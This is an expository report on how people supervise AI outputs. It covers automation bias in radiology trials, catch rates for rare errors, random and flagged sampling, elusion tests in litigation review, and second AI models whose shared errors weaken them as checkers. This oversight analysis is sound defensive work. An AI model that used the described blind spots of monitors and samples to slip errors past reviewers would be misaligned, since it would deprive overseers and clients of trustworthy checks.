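In the experiments so far, the software mostly failed by not flagging a problem. A system that drafts or diagnoses also gives an answer, and a wrong answer can bias the reviewer towards it. In an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it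 was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

The researchers simulated the AI and made it give wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 test cases. A product with that error rate would be unlikely to last in a clinic, and more frequent errors should, if anything, have made the radiologists more careful. The study also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the fall is due to the loss of useful help.

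Experience protected people more fully in another study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

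People sometimes follow a system's wrong advice even after judging the case correctly themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists categorised breast images and separately recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they changed the recommendation to match a wrong AI risk estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3%. A firm that tested only whether its reviewers could recognise errors would miss this deference.

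In one recent randomised trial of advice from language models, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 written cases with images. Some worked alone, and the rest saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. When both the model's diagnosis and its reasoning were wrong, doctors who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 31% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave the model's wrong first choice 80% of the time. Of the three formats, the list was the one in which doctors followed the model's errors most often, but the comparison is rough because the model made different mistakes in each format.

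A hard case can mislead a doctor and an AI model in the same way, so a doctor who agrees with the model's wrong answer isn't necessarily deferring to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this overlap in 260 consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them in only some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. The doctors also included the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6%) than without it (62.3%). The company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

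Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez cites another randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had taken a course in AI literacy, but considers the evidence on harm too limited to show how large or lasting the effect is.

### Why a better system can lower the catch rate

As a system improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers become less likely to notice those that remain. Yet the system's better record seems to justify assigning more systems to each reviewer.

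The reviewer in the running example checks 72 outputs a day from 1.8 systems, and 5% of those outputs are wrong. The table shows what could happen if an update cut the error rate to 1% and the firm responded by assigning the reviewer five systems. The catch rates in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Outputs per day | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Errors caught | Released errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
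| Old version, 1.8 systems | 72 | 3.6 | 80% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| New version, 1.8 systems | 72 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| New version, 5 systems | 200 | 2.0 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| New version, 5 systems | 200 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the catch rate held at 80%, the firm could run nearly three times as many systems and still release fewer errors than before. Once the catch rate drops below 64%, the reviewer releases more errors a day than with the old version. In the last row, each client is better off because 0.5% of outputs contain errors instead of 1%, but the professional who signs the outputs is responsible for more errors in total.

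Again, the manager would not see the problem in the log of caught errors. The log would show one catch a day, the same as if the system were wrong in only 0.6% of outputs and the reviewer still caught 80% of the errors.

It is uncertain how far the catch rate would fall. Part of the drop would come from haste, since the reviewer now has 1.8 minutes per output instead of five. The effect of rarer errors is harder to estimate. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts roughly in proportion to the percentage-point gap in prevalence, and the gap between 5% and 1% is small. Most of their studies compared targets present about half the time with targets present 2% to 5% of the time, so a reviewer of decent software may already have shifted most of the way. The smartphone game suggests a much steeper fall for very rare errors. Neither result is precise enough to predict the catch rate,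 so a firm would have to measure it again after each major improvement.

### Overriding correct work

Reviewers can also do harm by changing outputs that were right. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer properly repairs every error caught, the share of outputs that are wrong after review is

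e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces the overall error rate only if w, the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, is less than e × c ÷ (1 − e), where e is the system's error rate and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the limit is 4.2% for a system that is wrong 5% of the time and 0.8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

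*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this formula. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, after either an AI system or another radiologist had marked them. The first readers were wrong in 446 of 1,760 readings. The second readers corrected 213 of those errors, a catch rate of 48%, and made 68 correct readings wrong, about 5% of all correct readings. Review therefore reduced the errors from 446 to 301. If the first readers had been wrong only 5% of the time and the second readers had corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, review would have raised the error rate to about 7.5%.

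That projection is pessimistic, because people raise fewer false alarms when cancers are rare. It also counts all errors equally. Most of the 68 errors were false alarms, which lead to more tests, but 13 were cancers that the AI had marked correctly and the second reader dismissed.

The second readers did not generally defer to the first opinion. They were about twice as likely to overturn an equally wrong opinion if it came from the AI. They corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew who the first reader was, and 13.6% when they did not. One of the researchers worked for the software's maker.

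Reviewers may become fussier when real errors are scarce. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened their idea of what belonged in it, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. A lawyer checking a good system's contracts for unreasonable clauses might likewise start objecting to acceptable ones, although these experiments did not involve legal work.

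Whether a person plus AI does worse than the AI alone seems to depend partly on which of them is better at the task. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez found, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model scored 92% by itself. The doctors decided how to use the model and were not reviewing a finished answer, and the cases were written summaries in which somebody had already chosen the relevant facts. Even so, the doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that did much better than they did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may leave doctors even less to add on such cases.

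In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the AI was right in 74.0% of readings by itself and 80.8% after a second reader reviewed its work. The radiologists who served as first readers averaged 84.5% alone. The AI with a reviewer was therefore less accurate than the average radiologist working without AI, although the first and second readers were different people.

Combining human reviewers with AI can work. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

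### Remedies

Planting known errors in the work has the best experimental record of any remedy for missing rare errors. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs did not help. The only method that worked was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

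Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the ordinary targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. The added displays worked equally well whether they were spread out or grouped in the middle, although only half of the grouped displays contained targets. Later experiments suggested the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

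However, when students searched for both T and O, planted targets mainly improved the search for whichever letter the researchers planted more often. If the same holds for legal work, planting invented citations would help a reviewer find invented citations but not real cases that the system has misapplied. The method also does not always beat existing practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

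Planted errors also take up reviewing time. At Becker and colleagues' rate of one planted display in six, 12 of the reviewer's 72 daily checks would go to planted outputs, and the reviewer could fully check 1.5 systems instead of 1.8.

Some misses happen when people who have pressed the same key many times press it again automatically. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), letting people correct their last response sharply reduced misses. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that later work found only a marginal benefit when the search was difficult. An undo button might help a doctor who approves a renewal by reflex, but it would do little for an error that takes thought to find.

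Some educators want trainees to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) recommend a teaching method of this kind in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, but they report no test of whether it prevents errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* provides some indirect, discouraging evidence. Participants interpreted X-ray images before they saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, or 9.6 among students. Answering first therefore did not stop people from abandoning correct answers. It may have reduced the harm from wrong feedback, but the study cannot show this because it had no group that saw the AI's answer at once.

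A reviewer who works out every answer independently does most of the work the system was meant to save, so a firm would have to reserve this method for its riskiest outputs or for a sample.

Results on whether explanations help are mixed. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, a larger gain than with either of the other formats. But the trial's figures give little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help doctors spot the model's mistakes. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated the model's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, which may account for some of the gain.

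A small mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found that trying to change radiologists' attitudes to the AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors. Explanations can make advice more useful without making people better at rejecting it when it is wrong.

Breaks helped Mackworth's participants, and Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents and adding deliberate pauses, because people who keep answering approval requests stop paying attention to them, but they did not test these measures. Breaks should help most with continuous monitoring. They may help less with document review, given that Evans and colleagues'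 radiologists read well for three hours when cancers were common.

The cockpit experiments support removing other tasks during checking to reduce complacency, since people with nothing else to watch noticed failures very well. Reviewers could also do the task themselves from time to time, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* cites as an established way to prevent complacency. Both measures reduce the number of systems a reviewer can cover. If reviewers currently handle calls and emails between checks, protecting the 360 minutes for checking means moving that work to other hours. Producing one output by hand also takes time in which they could have checked several.

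## Checking only part of the output

A reviewer who spends five minutes on every output can cover 1.8 systems in a 360-minute day, and fewer once breaks or planted errors take up time. A firm that wants a much higher ratio has to leave most outputs unread. The number of errors it releases then depends on how it chooses which outputs to check, and it can learn about the unread outputs only by sampling them.

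### Random and flagged checks

Suppose the reviewer is now responsible for nine systems. Together they produce 9 × 40 = 360 outputs a day, and 2% of these, or 7.2, are wrong. The reviewer still has time to check 72 outputs, one in five, and still recognises 80% of the wrong outputs among those checked.

If the reviewer picks the 72 at random, they should contain a fifth of the errors, or 1.44. The reviewer catches 80% of those, about 1.15, and the other 6.05 reach clients. Now suppose that a risk score flags 72 outputs and that these contain 90% of the errors, or 6.48. The reviewer catches 5.18 and the firm releases 2.02, of which the score missed 0.72 and the reviewer read and passed 1.30. In general:

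released errors = wrong outputs × (1 − share of errors among the checked outputs × catch rate)

| Arrangement | Outputs checked per day | Wrong outputs among them | Errors caught | Released errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random checks | 72 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| One reviewer, flags that contain 50% of errors | 72 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| One reviewer, flags that contain 90% of errors | 72 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
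| Five reviewers, everything checked | 360 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

If the flagged outputs contain 90% of the errors, one reviewer who reads only those does almost as well as five who read everything. Flagging may also raise the reviewer's catch rate, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common, and 9% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 2% of all outputs. But the firm has to know that the flags are this good, and it can't learn that from the reviewer's log, because the reviewer catches about five errors a day among the flagged outputs whether the unflagged ones contain one error or twenty.

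### The rule of three

Random checks catch few errors, but they let a firm estimate the error rate of everything its systems produce. Suppose that a reviewer checks n outputs at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, and the reviewer never misses an error, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

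(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After one day of 72 clean checks, the upper bound is about 4%, twice the true error rate in the example. After a five-day week with no errors found, it falls to 0.8%. Lijo's figure of 352 clean audits comes from this calculation. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the reviewer would need 3,000 clean checks, which would take more than eight weeks. If the reviewer finds one error in n checks, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n.

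The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share c of them, errors are found at the rate c × p, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (c × n). The bound after a clean day then rises from 4.2% to 5.2% at a catch rate of 80%, and to 8.3% at 50%. In the example, a reviewer with an 80% catch rate would find no errors on nearly one day in three, even though the systems were producing seven wrong outputs a day. People also start to miss errors during long clean runs, so such a run may partly reflect a falling catch rate.

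Errors that cluster can make the sample less informative than its size suggests. A contract system that misreads one landlord's template may get every lease from that landlord wrong and everything else right. If the reviewer draws outputs at random from the whole month, the rule still holds for that month. But a reviewer who saves time by opening several outputs from the same batch learns less from each one. A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, gives the number of independent checks that the sample is worth:

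effective checks = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of outputs checked in each batch and r is the correlation between errors in the same batch. If the reviewer checks eight outputs in each of nine batches, and r is 0.4, the 72 checks are equivalent to about 19 independent ones (72 ÷ 3.8). If the reviewer finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then roughly 16% instead of 4%.

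Clean checks are also weak evidence about a system that has since changed. If the supplier updates the software every two weeks, the reviewer can make at most 720 random checks on each version. Even if all of them are clean, the upper bound on the error rate falls only to 0.4%, or 0.5% if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and it gets that low only on the last day before the next update, when the count starts again. A new prompt or an unfamiliar type of client can also make earlier checks less informative. Any schedule that relaxes review after a fixed number of cases, such as Utah's for prescription renewals, therefore needs a rule for what happens after an update.

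### Finding out what the flags miss

A firm that relies on flags can reserve some checks for a random sample of outputs that the score did not flag. Suppose the reviewer uses 12 of the 72 daily checks this way, and the score flags only 60 outputs. If the 12 outputs that lose their flags were as risky as the other flagged ones, the firm would release about 0.9 more errors a day. The increase should be smaller than that, because the firm can remove flags from the 12 with the lowest scores.

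Each random check then represents 25 of the 300 unflagged outputs, so finding one error suggests there are about 25 among the 300. Over a month of 20 working days, the reviewer makes 240 such checks. If 0.25% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, as in the example with good flags, the reviewer has a 62% chance of finding no errors all month. Allowing for the reviewer's 80% catch rate, a month with no errors found shows only that fewer than 1.6% of unflagged outputs are wrong, which could still mean four or five released errors a day. To show that the rate is below 0.25%, the reviewer would need to make 1,500 checks without finding an error, which would take about six months.

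The firm can't shorten this by checking more flagged outputs, because those checks wouldn't reveal mistakes that the risk score misses, such as errors in a new kind of clause that nobody anticipated when the firm built the score.

### Document review in litigation

Lawyers in American civil cases have sampled unread documents for more than a decade, and courts have ruled on how they may do it. (Auditors also rely on samples, under their own standards.) Each side in a lawsuit must hand over *responsive* documents, meaning those that fall within the other side's requests. A large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of files to find them.

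*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, technology-assisted review. Lawyers label a set of example documents as responsive or not, and the software learns from the labels and ranks the rest. Lawyers then read the documents the software puts forward and decide on each one. They stop at some point in the ranking, and nobody reads the documents below it.

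Two figures measure how well the review worked. *Recall* is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. *Elusion* is the share of the discarded documents that are responsive. In an *elusion test*, a lawyer reads a random sample of the discarded documents, much as the reviewer in the example reads 12 unflagged outputs a day.

Andrew Peck was the first American judge to approve the method. He called it acceptable "in appropriate cases" in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), a suit by five women against an advertising group. According to Outsourcing Law (2012), the defence agreed to train its software in seven rounds and then read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had discarded. It also agreed to show the plaintiffs the whole sample except for privileged documents, which lawyers may keep confidential.

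The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within two points at 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the proportion that needs the largest sample. A small correction for the limited size of the collection reduces the result to 2,399. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how the legal-technology field developed "an odd fixation" on this number and built it into a rule for when to stop reading.

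A federal court in Illinois approved a more thorough test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Each side that used the software had to draw random samples of 500 documents it had found responsive, 500 its human reviewers had rejected, and 2,000 the software had excluded without anyone reading them. A lawyer who knew the case then read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Mixing the groups may also have made the lawyer less likely to miss responsive documents, because they were more common in the mixture than among the discarded documents alone.

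Here is how the calculation works for an invented collection of 200,000 documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found responsive | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 10,000 | 500 | 25 | 500 |
| Excluded unread by the software | 170,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 5,100 |

Elusion in the unread pile is 60 ÷ 2,000 = 3%, and recall is 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 500 + 5,100) = 76%. Given the margin of error on the 60 documents alone, recall could be from about 72% to 81%. The Illinois order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or just repeated what the other side already had.

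A low elusion rate can hide poor recall. If the same review had found only 1,800 responsive documents, and 3% of the 170,000 discards were still responsive, it would have missed nearly three out of four responsive documents. Parties have therefore argued about which figure to use. The law firm Sidley describes such a dispute in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), where the two sides also disagreed about how precise the estimate should be. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 3,400 documents. The defence proposed 95% and five points, which requires 385.

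Even the larger samples measure recall less precisely than their stated margins suggest. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate, which may expose a major failure but "cannot guarantee success". If one document in a hundred is responsive, a random sample of 2,400 from the whole collection contains about 24 responsive documents. Recall is estimated from the share of those 24 that the review found, so an estimate of 75% has a margin of about 17 percentage points, not two. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), a federal court in Virginia addressed this by setting a margin of three points for recall itself. The party had to enlarge its sample of rejected documents until it reached that margin or had read 2,500.

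### When the software makes the final decision

Generative AI can now make the first decision on each document in place of a lawyer. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports on *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn used a language model to decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive. The model compared each document with written criteria, without learning from examples beforehand, and people checked samples from each category of decision. At a minute per document, reading everything would take about 3,400 hours, and reading a sample of 2,400 would take 40 hours.

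The plaintiffs did not challenge this use of the model, but they asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request in June 2026 because they had not identified a specific gap in what LinkedIn produced. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the party holding the discarded documents can measure elusion, so the other side has to show that something is missing without the most useful evidence. The ruling does not establish how accurate the model was. DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, still regards elusion and recall as important parts of a defensible review, even when the other side cannot demand to see them.

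Other cases have led to more disclosure. Two days after the LinkedIn order, according to Berman and colleagues, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive. Later that month, eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reported an agreement in *James v. Cerebras* that required the parties to disclose their prompts and to sample the documents the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a two-point margin of error. The parties expected no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be responsive, a measure known as elusion. In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal found in December 2025 that AI-assisted review is generally acceptable where it supplements human review, but doubted whether language models could handle the complexity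 of the case before it.

Other professions can use the same sampling method, but most could not accept a similar rate of misses. A litigant only has to make a reasonable search, so a review with 76% recall can be acceptable even though it misses nearly a quarter of the responsive documents. A doctor could not accept a system that let through a quarter of all dangerous prescriptions. Document review also covers a fixed collection, so a lawyer can finish the test before producing anything, while a contract or prescription system keeps generating new work.

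### A second AI as the checker

A second AI model can check all 360 outputs a day, which the human reviewer doesn't have time to do. The firm can then send the reviewer the 72 outputs that the second model rates most likely to be wrong. If these contain 90% of the errors, the firm releases two errors a day. If the second model makes many of the same mistakes as the first, the 72 might contain only half of the errors, and the firm would release 4.3 errors a day. The outputs not sent to the reviewer would then be wrong 1.25% of the time instead of 0.25%.

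Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, this rises to 5%, ten times as many, although neither model is less accurate. With a correlation of 0.3, both models accept about 2.5% of false claims.

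Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this overlap. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

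Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by Kish's formula the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had judged independently. The panel's majority vote was no more accurate than its best single member.

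People often disagree about such sentences too, so the models might do better at checking a date or a sum. But models also fail on the same problems in mathematics, where the answers are clear. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 problems and found that every model got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. A firm does better if it uses a second model only to raise doubts, because two wrong models may still give different answers, and the disagreement would alert a person.

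Buying the second model from a different company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with published weights, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. Each model's own accuracy mattered more. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That figure would be far lower in a firm whose outputs are 98% correct, because a much larger share of the test claims were false.

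Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present each model with a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A firm could likewise ask separately whether a lease makes the tenant pay for repairs and whether it makes the landlord pay. But two models that both consistently name the wrong party would pass this test. The researchers also trained a detector to find such hidden errors. It rated a false claim as more suspect than a true one 82% of the time on familiar types of data, but only about 65% of the time on new types. Guessing would give 50%.

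A checker that works differently from the drafting system may make fewer of the same errors. For example, a program that looks up every citation in a case database does not depend on a language model's memory of the case. Like any citation check, though, it misses real cases that the drafting system has misapplied.

Firms should also be careful about testing an AI checker only on planted errors. The checker might find 90% of those and still miss half of the drafting system's mistakes, because the two models may have learned from similar data. Having people check a random sample of the outputs that both models accept gives better evidence. In the example, if 0.25% of those outputs are wrong, the reviewer has a 62% chance of finding no errors in a month's 240 checks. If 1.25% are wrong, the chance falls to 9%.

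## Whether supervisors lose the skill to check

Whichever outputs a firm checks, it needs someone who can tell whether they are right, and most professionals learned to do that by doing the work themselves. A lawyer who has drafted fifty leases knows where leases go wrong. Once a system drafts them, the lawyer may slowly lose that knowledge, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A junior who joins later may never acquire it.

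Either problem would lower the catch rate, which strongly affects the oversight ratio. When 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer in the running example releases 0.72 errors a day at a catch rate of 80% and twice as many at 60%. To get back to 0.72, the reviewer would have to cut the load from 1.8 systems to 0.9, so losing a quarter of the ability to spot errors halves the number of systems the reviewer can safely cover. Spending longer on each output might help a reviewer who was rushing, but it wouldn't help one who no longer knows what to look for.

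Losing a skill and never learning it require different tests. To detect a loss, researchers have to watch the same people work without the system twice, once before they start using it and once after. To detect a failure to learn, they have to compare people who trained with the system to those who trained without it.

Scientific American reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. Measurements of skill loss are much rarer, and two of the most useful come from colonoscopy.

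### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for polyps in the lining of the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Clinics already record how often each endoscopist finds something, so researchers can track this skill over time.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland did without AI. It compared those from the three months before their clinics introduced AI with those from the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

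| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 (of 5,013 in all) |
| Time of the second measurement | While the doctors used AI for other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% |

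The difference in timing may explain much of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were switching between AI-assisted and unassisted examinations, and may have carried habits from one to the other. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less far across the screen when the software is on. If the Polish doctors kept looking less widely when it was off, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they could still recognise one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect fades once the AI is gone.

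The studies also counted different things. The Polish study counted adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm, while the Norwegian study counted polyps that doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 mm. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. A doctor who had stopped noticing the smallest growths would therefore look worse by the Polish measure but might look unchanged by the Norwegian one.

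Neither study had a control group that never used AI. In Poland, other changes at the clinics during those months, such as in the patients or the workload, could have contributed to the fall. In Norway, the less experienced doctors saw older patients in the last phase (a median age of 61, up from 56) and a smaller share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease (15%, down from 26%). Doctors find polyps more often in older people and much less often in people with that disease, so the change in patients should have raised detection and could have hidden a decline. The published comparison of the first and last phases adjusts for differences between endoscopists but not for these differences between patients. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice over that period, although detection showed no clear trend over time.

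The Norwegian study was larger, but it cannot rule out a moderate loss. Pedersen and colleagues designed it to detect a change of five percentage points. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Among the six experienced doctors, who most resemble the Polish group, detection fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Polish estimate is also imprecise, since a fall of six points across 1,443 examinations has a margin of error of about four and a half points.

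The studies make it plausible that doctors look less carefully on their own while they rely on AI for part of their work, but there is no sign in them of a large loss that persists after the AI is gone. Results varied between doctors. In Norway, six of the 13 detected less at the end than at the start, five detected more and two stayed the same. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. But all these doctors kept steering the camera and inspecting the bowel themselves. A lawyer who only reads finished contracts gives up much more of the task, and the colonoscopy studies can't show how quickly that lawyer's skill would fade.

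### Skill loss in an accounting firm

A 2023 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describes an accounting firm that came closer to full automation. For years, the firm's software handled the accounting for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, staff found they could no longer do the work themselves, although they had been responsible for it throughout.

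Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. People who rely on software that works become complacent, let their own skills lapse and check its output less carefully. The loss of skill then makes them depend on the software even more. Staff and managers may not notice any of this while the software runs, because the accounts still come out on time.

That is a harder problem for oversight than the one in colonoscopy. Clinics keep a running count of detections, but an accounting firm has no such count, and the decline would not show up in its log of caught errors. The case study shows that a firm can lose the ability to do a task it still signs for. It covers only one firm, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the software arrived, so it can't show how common such losses are or how long they take.

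### Learning with AI help

Several randomised trials published in 2026 tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. The most often cited, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), gave 52 mostly junior software developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

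The gap between developers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is what a reviewer does. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial and sells a coding assistant, the developers without AI made more mistakes while working and probably learned from fixing them.

Some of the developers with AI learned as much as those without it. Seven of them asked the assistant only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65%. Four let it write everything and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their code, and they had the lowest average, 24%, and were the slowest. These groups are small and the developers chose their own way of working, so the weaker ones may have asked for more help. Still, a junior reviewer who passes every doubtful clause to a second AI model works in much the same way as the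 group that learned least.

Other trials found similar short-term effects. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, a 2026 experiment with 55 programming students, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. But someone who forgets a line may still be able to find a fault in it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading test in which 168 people answered questions with or without AI before the researchers removed it. On the last three questions, those who had used AI solved 76% and the others 89%. The AI users also skipped more questions. People don't lose reading skill in a few minutes, so the AI users had probably become less willing to make an effort, which would look like a loss of skill in any test of reviewers.

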